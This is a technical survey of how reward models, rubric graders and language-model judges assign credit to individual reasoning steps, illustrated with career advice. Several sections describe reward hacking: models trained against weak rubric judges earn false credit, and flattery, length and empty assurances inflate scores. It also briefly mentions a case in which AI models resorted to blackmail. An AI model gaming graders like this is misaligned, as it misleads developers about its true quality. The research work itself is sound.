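A process reward model scores each step directly, but it must be trained on labeled steps. OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in mathematical solutions as good, neutral or bad. It is cheaper to generate labels by having a model continue the solution several times from each step. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the usual method, which labels each step with the share of its continuations that reach the reference answer.

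The human labels describe whether a step is sound, while the rerun label is the value after the step. *MedPRMBench* (2026) objects that rerun labels undervalue early steps that are sound but don't lead to the right answer. That is a fault if we want to know whether the reasoning is valid. To assign credit, we also need to know the value before the step, because a step's advantage is the change in value. A step that raises the chance of success from 0.10 to 0.25 on a hard question gets a label of 0.25, while a useless step on an easy question may get 0.90. *MICA* (2026), which trains models to give emotional support, avoids this problem by rewarding the change in a simulated user's state. Rewarding the state itself can make a poor reply look good when the conversation was already going well.

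Advice has no reference answer for the reruns to reach. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that step labels are hard to define when it is unclear whether a step is correct. For example, the step "A flat refusal could hurt the friend" is probably true, but it may still not improve the advice.

One solution is to derive step labels from reward models that score whole answers. In *OpenPRM*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers to each prompt and scored them with existing reward models. They then merged nearly identical sentences at the same point in different answers to form a tree, and gave each sentence the average score of the answers that passed through it. If answers that open with a question about savings average 1.5 and those that open with congratulations average 0.9, the question gets the better label. This is close to resampling, but it reuses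 the same 64 answers at every point. Any bias in the original reward models passes into the sentence labels.

People can label reasoning steps when the steps have a fixed form. *PEER* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the reasoning behind an emotionally supportive reply into three steps: analysing the conversation, inferring the person's emotional state and choosing a strategy. Twenty trained annotators marked each step true or false and compared the final replies. Their agreement, measured by multi-rater kappa, was 0.69 on the steps and 0.56 on the replies, after the researchers excluded replies on which no two annotators agreed. The steps may have been easier to judge because naming someone's emotion is closer to a factual question than choosing the better reply.

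*PEER* gives 0.5 points for each step its reward model approves and 0.5 for a final reply at least as good as the reference. A response with three approved steps and a reply worse than the reference earns 1.5 points for content, while one with a single approved step and a better reply earns 1.0. This makes sense only if good steps matter more than the reply, or if the step labels are much more trustworthy than the label on the reply.

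Other projects get step scores from simulated users or language-model judges, and each scoring rule favours certain steps:

- *EIBench* (2026) rewards each turn that makes a simulated user less upset or more willing to engage. A question about how long the savings would last could lose credit because it is unwelcome.
- *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) has a judge score each action for exploration and contribution. Any action the agent could have taken but didn't gets the lowest possible score, so continuing can never lower the agent's process reward, even if it already has a good idea.
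- *R2-Write* (2026) has a judge assess whether a moment of reflection found a real problem, proposed a suitable revision and led to that revision in the final text. This shortened the traces by 20% without losing the gains in writing quality. The last criterion at least connects the step to the answer, though the model might have made the same revision without it.

*VersaPRM* covers many subjects, but the ones it reports on have right answers. It reports that process reward models trained on mathematics did poorly in other fields, and introduces one trained on synthetic reasoning. On multiple-choice law questions, the new model improved on majority voting by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for a model trained on mathematics. This is useful evidence about transfer between subjects, but a law exam is much easier to grade than advice about a friend's start-up.

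### Replacing a token with nothing

A third approach looks inside the reward model to find which words produced its score. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, updated in October, ask how much the score would change if one token carried no information. Let E be the list of embeddings that represent the text inside the reward model, eᵢ the embedding of token i, and e₀ the embedding of a null token. The token's influence is

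Iᵢ = R(E) − R(E with eᵢ replaced by e₀)

The null token is normally the model's padding token, which fills empty space and almost never appears within a response.

Calculating this directly for 500 tokens would take 500 extra runs of the reward model. Wu and colleagues instead estimate it from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes as each number in an embedding changes:

Iᵢ ≈ (gradient of R with respect to eᵢ) · (eᵢ − e₀)

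Suppose embeddings had only two numbers. If the token's embedding is (1.0, 0.5), the null token's is (0.2, 0.1) and the gradient is (0.3, −0.2), the estimated influence is 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16. One forward and one backward pass through the reward model give the gradients for all the tokens. The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly as the token's embedding moves toward the null token's, which may be badly wrong for a word like "not" in "do not resign".

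The method then uses these influences to adjust the process reward model's score for the step, Rₛ:

reward of token i = Rₛ + 0.5 · wᵢ · Rₛ, where wᵢ = |Iᵢ| / Σⱼ |Iⱼ|

Suppose a step has a score of 0.8 and four tokens whose influences are 0.3, 0.1, −0.5 and 0.1. Their rewards are 0.92, 0.84, 1.00 and 0.84. The third token lowered the step's score, yet it gets the largest reward because the formula ignores the sign of its influence. The final rewards therefore don't show which tokens helped. Wu and colleagues tried a version that kept the sign, but it worked less well in training.

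On seven mathematics tests, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 48.0% after training on right answers alone, 50.6% when every token also received its step's score, and 53.8% with the token rewards. But the token-reward average fell to 50.0% with a different process reward model, and to 50.3% when the null token was the marker that ends a response. That marker probably affects the score by itself, because the reward model has learned to associate it with a complete answer.

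The reported gains are all on tasks with checkable answers (mathematics, programming and questions about images), and a checker still graded the final answers during training. Using the method on advice would require a process reward model that is reliable for advice. Even then, the influences would describe how the reward model processes a fixed text. If the sentence about savings led the model that wrote the text to recommend staying, blanking out that sentence would still leave the recommendation in place, so the recommendation may keep most of the credit.

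### Fitting the question or fitting together

A good score for advice should depend on who asked for it. In an early test, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) changed the input to small reward models that had learned to predict whether mathematical solutions were right (*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*). Removing the question barely changed the models' scores. Changing the numbers in the question so that they no longer matched the solution, or cutting out reasoning steps, changed the scores much more.

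Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess whether a solution is coherent more than whether it solves the problem. Their results show how much this depends on the models involved. The table below gives the average accuracy over four mathematics tests when a reward model chose the best of several answers.

| What the reward model saw | Best of 16 answers from a 7B Qwen model | Best of 8 answers from a 1B Llama model |
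|---|---|---|
| The right question | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| No question | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| A different question | 65.4% | 24.0% |
| No reward model, one answer | 64.4% | 24.8% |

For the Llama model, removing the question reduced a ten-point gain by three points, and substituting a wrong question eliminated the gain. So these reward models used the question when they had it, at least to check that the solution matched. They may still have worked without it because a mathematical solution usually repeats the important facts.

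A reward model that checks for consistency can catch a contradiction but may miss an omission. If the trace says that the savings cover six months when the user wrote six weeks, the model might well detect the error. If the trace never mentions the savings, it contains no contradiction, and the advice may score just as well as if it had mentioned them. The step that mentions the savings may therefore earn no credit. A step that changes direction, such as "wait, this assumes you could get your old job back", could even lose credit for interrupting a smooth argument.

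Newer tests suggest that reward models still favor fluent text. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) warns that a process reward model that confuses fluency with correct reasoning will reward plausible but flawed steps. *EST-PRM* (2026) added redundant restatements or empty phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition" to reasoning, without changing whether it was correct. The process reward models were vulnerable to such changes, but each had its own main weakness, so researchers can't fix them all by correcting for one bias.

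*Poolwise* (2026) describes a more careful test of whether scores depend on the prompt. It scores each response under its own prompt, rewordings of it, unrelated prompts of similar length, and related prompts that ask for something else. The last comparison would be the most useful for advice, because a reward model that gives "stay for now" the same score whether the user has six weeks of savings or three years can't properly credit the step that mentions the savings.

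### The right choice for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models write out their reasons before choosing between two answers, which lets researchers compare those reasons with people's. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Alibaba's Qwen team, made this comparison for 19 models. The researchers took an existing collection of human experts' explanations for their preferences and used GPT-5 to split each explanation into separate points, such as "answer A exceeds the length limit". Each tested model listed five reasons and chose an answer. Another model then matched those reasons to the human points, with each reason counting for at most one point. The resulting score, called rationale consistency, is the average share of the human points that the tested model found.

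In one case, a user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. The expert preferred answer B because A left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the length limit, but also noted that B missed part of the message. OpenAI's o3 chose B and found three of these four points. The smaller o3-mini also chose B but found none of them. It praised B for its emoji and for saying its advertisements were under 100 characters.

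Across the whole test, o3 and o3-mini chose about equally well, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on consistency, which may be better than it sounds, because a second human expert would probably miss some of the first expert's points too. The gap between o3 and o3-mini is more informative, since both were scored against the same lists.

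Although o3-mini's bad reasons did no harm in the Tips example, where it judged whole answers, they would do harm if it were judging steps. A reward model that preferred B because of its "Under 100 Characters" label would credit the step that added the label and give nothing to the step that counted the characters.

Wang and colleagues then trained reward models with GRPO, using a reward that multiplies two scores:

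reward = outcome × rationale

The outcome is 1 if the model chooses the same answer as the human and 0 otherwise. The rationale score is higher when the model finds more of the human points and lists them earlier. Suppose there are four human points and the model's first, third and fourth reasons match three of them. The share of the model's reasons that match so far is 1/1 at the first, 2/3 at the third and 3/4 at the fourth, so the rationale score is (1 + 0.67 + 0.75)/4 = 0.60. If the matches came third, fourth and fifth, the score would be 0.36. A wrong choice gets a reward of zero regardless of the rationale score. Both factors are necessary because a model trained on the rationale score alone began making choices that didn't follow from its own reasons.

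| Measure | Before training | Trained on outcome only | Trained on outcome × rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, general tasks | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Training on the outcome alone improved the model's choices but made its reasons worse. Checking for evidence takes effort and earns no extra reward if a vague reason leads to the same choice. On RM-Bench, a test of subtle differences between answers, a 30-billion-parameter model scored 87.1% with the combined reward and 84.9% when trained on the outcome alone.

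Consistency on creative writing improved only slightly, which suggests that learning good reasons in one field transfers only partly to another. The model may also list a reason to justify a choice it had effectively already made, just as the motives stated in reasoning traces were a poor guide to what caused the blackmail. If the model's reasons match the expert's points, it is more likely to have judged well, but the match doesn't prove that those points decided the score.

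*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model without step labels to judge every step and then the whole solution, rewarding only the final judgment. The step judgments should improve whenever a correct final judgment depends on them, which is plausible for a long proof. For advice, though, the model may be able to predict whether people will like an answer from the answer's tone, so its step judgments could be poor.

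Good reasons are expensive to collect. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), whose method also trains on human critiques, says the method may not transfer to fully open-ended tasks that lack them. *RightDiff* (2026) had a large Qwen model write structured evaluations of its training pairs, then kept the evaluations whose predicted choice matched the original label. It beat the other open reward models on average across two standard tests. But a filter that checks only the choice would keep o3-mini's judgment of the Tips advertisements.

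### Length, flattery and pushing too far

The Bradley-Terry formula converts any consistent human preference into a score. If people choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, a perfectly fitted reward model scores the flattering answer higher by log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. Although people still choose the plainer answer almost half the time, training a model to maximise this score rewards adding flattery every time.

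Reward models can also favour length. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 between answer length and the scores of InternRM, a widely used reward model. The version they retrained on sentence comparisons and other data had a correlation of only 0.05. Some correlation is reasonable, since longer answers are sometimes better, but a step that only adds padding can gain credit from a reward model that favours length. Formatting can earn credit too, as o3-mini's praise for emoji suggests.

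These biases matter more the harder a developer selects for a high score. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's answers contains a phrase that earns the highest score even though the advice is bad. A developer who picks the best-scoring of 16 answers will get one of these about 1.6% of the time. The chance rises to 12% with 128 answers and 63% with 1,000. Choosing from more answers mostly finds better advice at first, but eventually it mostly finds answers that contain the phrase.

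Researchers call this over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) by letting a large reward model stand in for human judgment and training smaller ones to imitate it. As they selected harder for a high score from a small model, that score kept rising, but the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. For choosing the best of N answers, they fitted the curve

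true gain = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the original ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain is about 0.90 for the best of 16 answers, peaks at 1.00 near 150, and falls to 0.81 by 10,000.

The choice of reward model can matter under this pressure. Wang and colleagues trained a language model with each of their two 30-billion-parameter reward models, which were only 2.2 points apart on RM-Bench. In creative writing, the language model scored 69.1% with the reward model that had learned from human reasons and 62.0% with the other. On difficult general prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference within the margin of error. Wang and colleagues suggest that rewards based only on the outcome are easier to exploit in creative writing, where prompts often include requirements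 such as strict word limits.

### Good rankings from models with poor step scores

One defence of reward models is that most were never meant to score steps, and the evidence supports it. InternRM picked the better of two complete answers 87.6% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test, but its accuracy on OpenAI's human step labels was only 61.0%. A Llama reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained scored 84.8% and 51.8% on the same two tests. Their process reward model based on InternRM reached 91.1% and 68.1%, so training on sentences narrowed InternRM's gap only from 26.6 to 23.0 percentage points. Nikulkov found a similar weakness in an eight-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical answers without step labels. It scored 44.9 on a test of finding errors in reasoning, compared with 78.3 for a much larger model trained on step labels.

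A reward model that ranks complete answers well can therefore be useful even if its partial scores are noisy, but its good rankings are no reason to trust those partial scores. We can use it only to rank complete answers, and get the step credit from reruns. This takes more computing time than reading scores from a single trace, but it avoids using the reward model to score unfinished reasoning.

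Even so, ranking two reruns of the same trace is harder than most of these tests suggest. Answers from reruns started just before and just after the savings sentence share the same user, opening step and often recommendation. The real difference in quality may raise the reward model's score by 0.05, while an extra paragraph adds 0.10. Averaging over thousands of reruns removes random errors but not the bonus for length.

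The choice of reward model matters most when the trace comes from a model that was already trained against one. That same reward model would give high scores to any steps that exploit its flaws. A second reward model is a better choice, as long as its training data came from different people or rewarded answers for different reasons. If both learned from the same hurried human judgments, they are likely to overrate the same reassuring summary.

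## Rubric graders and the division of their scores among steps

A reward model outputs a score without reasons, so a developer can't easily tell whether career advice scored well for its analysis or its soothing tone. With a rubric grader, someone writes a list of criteria for the task, and a judge decides whether the answer meets each one. These separate verdicts are also easier to trace back to particular steps than a single score.

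### From criteria to a score

Experts write some rubrics, but language models write most of those used in training. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) had one model turn passages from scientific documents into about 100,000 questions, each with five to ten weighted criteria. A smaller model graded the answers using the passage and the criteria, while the model in training received only the question.

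A rubric for the user with six weeks of savings might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Takes account of the six weeks of savings | +3 |
| Considers the effect on the friendship | +2 |
| Suggests a practical way to limit the risk | +2 |
| Promises that the start-up will succeed | −3 |

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical scoring rule. It adds the absolute weights of the positive criteria an answer meets and the negative criteria it avoids, then divides by the sum of all the absolute weights. Advice that deals with the savings, limits the risk and promises nothing, but ignores the friendship, scores (3 + 2 + 3)/10 = 0.8. A blank answer scores 0.3 because it also promises nothing.

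Since the score is a weighted sum, a step's advantage is one too. If W is the sum of the weights with their signs ignored, then

advantage of a step = Σₖ (|wₖ|/W) · (change in the chance of satisfying criterion k)

Suppose reruns show that the savings sentence raises the chance of satisfying the first criterion from 0.70 to 0.95 and the third from 0.40 to 0.50, but lowers the second from 0.50 to 0.45 because the answer has less room for the friendship. The sentence's credit is 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.085. A single overall score would give the same total but would not show the small drop on the second criterion.

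Splitting the judgment can also reduce noise. Bhattarai and colleagues show that if the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, the variance of the total is the variance for one criterion divided by W²/Σwₖ². For the rubric above, that divisor is 100/26, or about 3.8. But if a confident tone makes the judge more generous on every criterion, those errors don't average out.

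Reruns are slow here because the judge has to grade every answer. Bhattarai and colleagues graded 2,048 answers at each training step, which took up most of the training time even though they gave every token in an answer the same advantage. Grading dozens of reruns from every point in each trace would take far longer, so researchers have looked for ways to divide a single score among the steps.

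### How DRACO divides the score

Gandhi and colleagues designed DRACO for agents that take dozens of turns to finish a task. They trained it in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that agents operate by writing code. Each step is one turn, in which the agent writes and runs a block of code.

In DRACO, the model makes six attempts at each task. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, first proposes criteria from the instruction alone. It then reads each attempt and adds criteria for the subgoals and mistakes it finds. For a request to follow the artists of every indie song in the user's playlists, the criteria included identifying the indie songs correctly and using only the user's own playlists. The judge merges the proposals into one list and marks each attempt on each criterion as a pass, a fail or not applicable. It also cites the steps responsible for each verdict. DRACO then drops any criterion that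 no attempt failed, since that criterion can't distinguish between the attempts.

If an attempt passes p of the remaining criteria and fails f, its reward is

R = (p − f) / (p + f)

An attempt with five passes and one fail gets 0.67. GRPO compares this with the other five attempts to give the whole attempt an advantage, A. To divide A among the steps, DRACO first gives each step a quality:

Qⱼ = pⱼ / (pⱼ + fⱼ)

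Here pⱼ and fⱼ are the numbers of passed and failed criteria for which the judge cited step j. A step that the judge never cited gets the average quality of the cited steps. The step's weight wⱼ is Qⱼ if A is zero or positive, and 1 − Qⱼ if A is negative. Every token in the step then gets the advantage

aⱼ = A · N · wⱼ / (nⱼ · Σₖ wₖ)

where nⱼ is the number of tokens in the step and N is the number in all the steps together. The table shows the result for three steps, first in an attempt that did better than its group and then in one that did worse.

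| Step | Tokens | Quality | Credit per token if A = +1 | Step total | Credit per token if A = −1 | Step total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.33 | 133 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 67 | −1.33 | −67 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | −2.67 | −133 |

The totals are 200 and −200, the same as if GRPO had given +1 or −1 to each of the 200 tokens. DRACO only changes how the credit is divided among the steps. In the better attempt, step 2 gets as much credit per token as step 1 because it has half the quality and half the length. Making a step longer doesn't increase its total.

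A step can, however, gain credit by being divided. If the agent had written step 1 as two turns, each with a quality of 1, the two would have received 80% of the credit instead of 67%. This matters little in AppWorld, which fixes the boundaries between turns. It would matter more in a trace about a career, where the boundaries between steps aren't fixed.

DRACO's step credit also differs from the advantage that reruns measure. The formula never reverses the sign of A, so it can't give negative credit to a harmful step in a good attempt or positive credit to a helpful step in a bad one. A "good" attempt is only one that scored above its group's average. In one attempt that the researchers traced, two criteria passed and three failed, so R was −0.2, but training still reinforced the attempt because the group's average was even lower. The first two of its seven steps got a perfect quality score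 because the judge cited them for only one criterion, a broad one that passed. Such thin evidence was typical, since the median number of criteria citing a step was one.

### What DRACO achieved

Gandhi and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 90 tasks without using AppWorld's tests of success. They used those tests only to evaluate the model and to train a second copy for comparison.

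| Training | Success on standard tasks | Success on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 49.7% |
| Random rewards | 74.0% | – |
| AppWorld's tests (a true checker) | 80.0% | 59.9% |
| Fixed rubric | 81.1% | 60.5% |
| Fixed rubric with step credit | 81.9% | 59.4% |
| New criteria for each task's attempts | 82.1% | 59.3% |
| DRACO (new criteria and step credit) | 85.3% | 61.5% |
| DRACO with the model as its own judge | 81.1% | 61.0% |

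Random rewards account for 4.6 points of the 15.9-point gain on standard tasks. The judge's rubric scores trained the model better than the checker's scores did, probably because the rubric can still rank six failed attempts, which all get the same score from the checker. GPT-5.4 is also stronger than the model being trained, and its criteria may have passed on some of its knowledge. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model did about as well when it judged its own attempts as it did with the checker.

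Step credit added 3.2 points on standard tasks when the criteria were new, but only 0.8 with the fixed rubric. On the harder tasks, adding it to the fixed rubric lowered the success rate by 1.1 points and the rate of success in all three of three runs by 3.7 points. The fixed rubric was probably too easy. After its scores levelled off at around training step 25, most attempts had no failed criteria. DRACO can't distinguish between the steps in such an attempt because they all have the same quality. This happened in 76% of attempts with the fixed rubric and 48% with new criteria.

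The researchers repeated the tests but not the training, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. On the stricter measure, the fixed rubric without step credit did best on the harder tasks, at 45.6% compared with DRACO's 43.9%.

Using the model as its own judge cut the cost of judging from $1,607 to $316. A quick version of this self-judge, the lenient grader in the earlier section on imperfect outcome measures, passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 failed. That rate rose during training, from 22.1% in the first quarter to 34.9% in the last. If the judge's other error rate had stayed the same, the measured effect of a step would have been about a sixth smaller by the end, even with no change in its true effect. For the training run in the table, Gandhi and colleagues let the model reason before judging and required three passes out of three. The model found writing criteria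 harder than applying them. It came up with only about a fifth of GPT-5.4's criteria, whereas GPT-5.4 reproduced 43% of its own when it read a different attempt at the same task.

Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that none of these results shows that the credit went to the right steps. They write that a model can improve even when the wrong steps are credited, and can fail to improve when the right ones are.

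### Other ways to place the credit

Misplaced credit can do harm. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) uses labels from a stronger language model to train a small model to predict which tokens in an answer are responsible for meeting or breaking each criterion. Tokens relevant to a met criterion gain credit and tokens relevant to a broken one lose it, on top of the usual advantage for the whole answer. On a test of following instructions, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model satisfied every instruction in a prompt 85.2% of the time with the small model's token weights, 83.0% with equal weights and 70.4% with random ones. On a second test, random weights did no worse than equal ones.

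This approach has difficulty with omissions, because something missing from an answer has no location in it. In one of the paper's examples, an answer was supposed to start with "My Answer:" but started with "Answer:", and the small model found hardly any relevant tokens in it. Similarly, if career advice ignores the friendship, it fails a criterion, but no sentence is clearly responsible. A judge that has to cite responsible steps, as DRACO's does, has the same problem.

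The sentence that meets a criterion may depend on an earlier one. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows for this when training models to answer questions about images. The judge cites the sentence that supports its verdict, and everything up to the end of that sentence shares the credit for the criterion. Later text gets none, which makes sense because it can't have caused what came before. In the start-up trace, this method would credit the first three steps for considering the friendship, including the restatement of the question, while DRACO would credit only the third. *V-Rubrics* therefore rewards early padding, while DRACO gives no credit to an early plan that led to the right consideration.

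Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr.Credit*, work with agents that search the web and write reports. For each criterion, a judge keeps a list of the supporting points the agent has found so far. A new web page earns credit only for what it adds to those lists:

credit of turn t = Σₖ (new support for criterion k)

The search that found the page also gets credit. The method scales these credits within the group of attempts and adds them to the advantage from the finished report's score. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 61.7 on four research tests, compared with 58.2 when trained on the report's score alone.

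This approach could suit a conversation about a job. If the model asked how long the user's savings would last and the user said six weeks, the question would earn credit. But only the first source of a fact gets credit, so a second source that confirms it may get none, however reassuring the confirmation. Steps that weigh facts already known may also get none because they add no new evidence, even though much of the skill in giving advice lies in such steps.

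*TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores each action by what it changes in the agent's surroundings. A language model writes the criteria for each type of task before training, which then needs no judge model. An action earns credit for revealing useful information or completing a subgoal, and loses credit if it is invalid. It also earns a bonus equal to the increase in the weighted share of conditions met so far, so an agent can't collect the bonus twice for the same achievement. The motivation was that a small Qwen model failed 96.5% of its early attempts, yet 72.2% of the actions in those failed attempts carried a useful signal. However, TRCA still uses the true final outcome, and its criteria rely on visible changes in the environment, neither of which is available for career advice.

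### Whose values the criteria carry

Rubrics can also grade the reasoning itself. *MoReBench* (2025) does this for 1,000 moral dilemmas, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. Experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each dilemma, 23,018 in all, with weights from −3 to +3. The criteria cover identifying the relevant considerations, weighing them clearly and logically, and giving helpful and harmless guidance. A judge checks a model's reasoning trace against these criteria.

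The models that *MoReBench* tested met about 80% of the criteria on avoiding harm, but fewer than half of those on weighing considerations against each other. The smallest model scored highest in three of the five model families, and a mid-sized one did in the other two. The paper suggests that larger models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less for the judge to credit. Correcting for length partly reversed the pattern.

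A high score therefore reflects what a model writes, which may not be what led to its decision. It also isn't strong evidence of a good answer. Across 14 models, scores for traces and final responses correlated at only 0.21, or 0.47 after correcting for length, and neither correlation was statistically significant. For some companies' models, the "trace" was a summary of the original text.

The comparison with the experts may be unfair to the models, which had to resolve the dilemmas while the experts listed what a good resolution should contain. For a more even comparison, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) has models write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas and counts how many of the experts' points appear in them.

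*MoReBench* tested whether its rubrics favour one conclusion by having experts write high-quality arguments for both possible choices in 30 dilemmas. The arguments for one side scored 0.53 on average and those for the other 0.55, a difference well within chance. But a comparison this small could easily miss a true difference of less than about 0.1. Similar averages also can't rule out that some rubrics favour one choice and some the other.

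A rubric that is neutral about the conclusion can still favor certain values. Of the 53 experts, 83% came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and 74% were men. A second expert reviewed each rubric, but both experts had a background in moral philosophy. The criteria reward listing many considerations and weighing them explicitly. A person who keeps a promise because it is a promise, or follows a religious teaching without weighing it against other things, might reason well by their own standards and still score badly.

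Two experts who independently checked which criteria a response met agreed well, with a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.51 for physicians in the Japanese health benchmark. This agreement shows that people can apply these criteria consistently, but other people might have chosen different criteria or weights.

The criteria's weights affect a step's credit as much as their wording does. In the start-up rubric, suppose the friendship step raises the chance of satisfying the friendship criterion by 0.30. With a weight of 2 out of 10, it earns 0.06, less than the savings sentence's 0.085. If the author had cared more about friendship and swapped those two weights, the friendship step would earn 0.09 and the savings sentence 0.055. The step with the most credit would change, even though the reruns and the judge's verdicts would be the same.

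For each dilemma in a companion set of 150, the experts wrote criteria from the standpoint of a single moral theory. Models did best with Kantian duties (65.9%) and utilitarianism (64.8%), and worse with Aristotle's virtue ethics (58.0%) and a theory that bases morality on bargains between self-interested people (56.7%). Naming the theory lets a user see which values a step's credit depends on. But all five theories are Western, and few people who ask for career advice could say which one they hold.

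### How far to trust the judge

A good rubric still needs a judge that applies it correctly. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges, collecting about 541,000 verdicts on pairs of answers. On MT-Bench, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with human experts' preferences 84.9% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.51. Across all 21 judges, kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than raw agreement.

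Agreement by chance, which the paper gives as the reason for the gap, explains only part of it. If chance agreement were one in three, as the paper assumes, 84.9% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.77. The agreement figure leaves out pairs that the humans called a tie, while kappa appears to include them, so much of the gap probably comes from judges handling ties differently from people. Ties matter for step credit because answers from just before and just after a step are often about equally good.

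Judges did much better when one answer was objectively right than when they had to match human preferences. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.88 on a test of objective correctness and 0.49 on the human preferences. Success on one type of question also didn't guarantee success on the other. Llama 3.3 came fifth out of 21 on preferences and twentieth on objective correctness. A developer who picks a judge by its record in mathematics may pick the wrong one for advice, or vice versa.

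A judge can also be consistent but still wrong. The small Qwen3 8B gave almost identical verdicts on repeated runs of the same pair, with a reliability of 0.99. But its choices depended on the order of the answers, and it favoured one position about 69% of the time. Repeating the comparison in the same order would not reveal this bias, but swapping the answers does. A rubric judge usually grades one answer at a time, so it avoids the problem. Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa, swapping positions, repeating verdicts and testing on at least two kinds of question.

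They did find that one problem, length bias, seems to have shrunk a good deal since 2023. The correlation between extra length and winning was below 0.011 for every judge. They warn that this result applies to one style of comparison. A rubric can reward length in another way, because a longer answer has more chances to meet each criterion.

### Answers written for the rubric

Training a model on rubric scores rewards it for exploiting the judge's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). They then had three leading models from different companies regrade the answers against the same criteria.

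The measure of exploitation was the share, by weight, of newly passed criteria that all three leading models rejected. Newly passed criteria were those the training judge had begun to pass since the previous check, 25 training steps earlier.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

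By the end of training, most of the model's apparent gains under the weak judge were false credit. The model's performance on a separate medical test peaked at training step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the weak judge's scores kept rising.

The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, the judge passed an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one that stated how long the savings would last but not what to do when they ran out. In the second, it inferred something the answer never said. It might take warm words about the friend as evidence that the answer had considered the friendship. In the third, it passed an answer that was on the right topic but didn't address the criterion, such as one that made general remarks about money but didn't deal with the six weeks. These mistakes suggest that a reasoning step that only touches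 on a subject would get as much credit as one that works it through. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions.

Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the original model. The three leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

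A likely cause is that about 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer contains is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. A rubric like this undervalues restraint in a reasoning trace. It gives credit for a step that adds a fifth consideration, but usually none for identifying that consideration as irrelevant or pointing out that a hopeful claim about the start-up has no support.

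Better judges help with mistakes in applying a rubric, but they cost more. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to tell when to stop training. They let the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would have been to write them without it. This gap narrows as the model absorbs the rubric. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 training steps of the point where the three leading models' scores peaked. With the stronger judge, it kept narrowing to the end even though the answers were getting worse by the rubric-free comparison, so the signal can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself.

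Other researchers change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) varies it by leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step. It checks for exploitation by having a stronger judge from another model family regrade the answers to unfamiliar questions. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty criteria before training starts. In *V-Rubrics*, a confirmed error from a list of known pitfalls cancels the credit the answer earned elsewhere. This veto is harsher than a negative weight and closer to the pass/fail gates that kept useless revisions from earning rewards in DRO.

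*MetaRubric* (2026) addresses a fault it calls "Vacuous Credit", which matters especially for advice. A judge gives a high score to empty assurances, generic safety advice or defensive qualifications, even though the answer has none of the content the criterion requires. The reassuring summary in the start-up trace could earn credit this way. To fix this, the paper makes coverage of the required content, and support for it, explicit parts of the credit, and revises the criteria during training in response to the model's answers.

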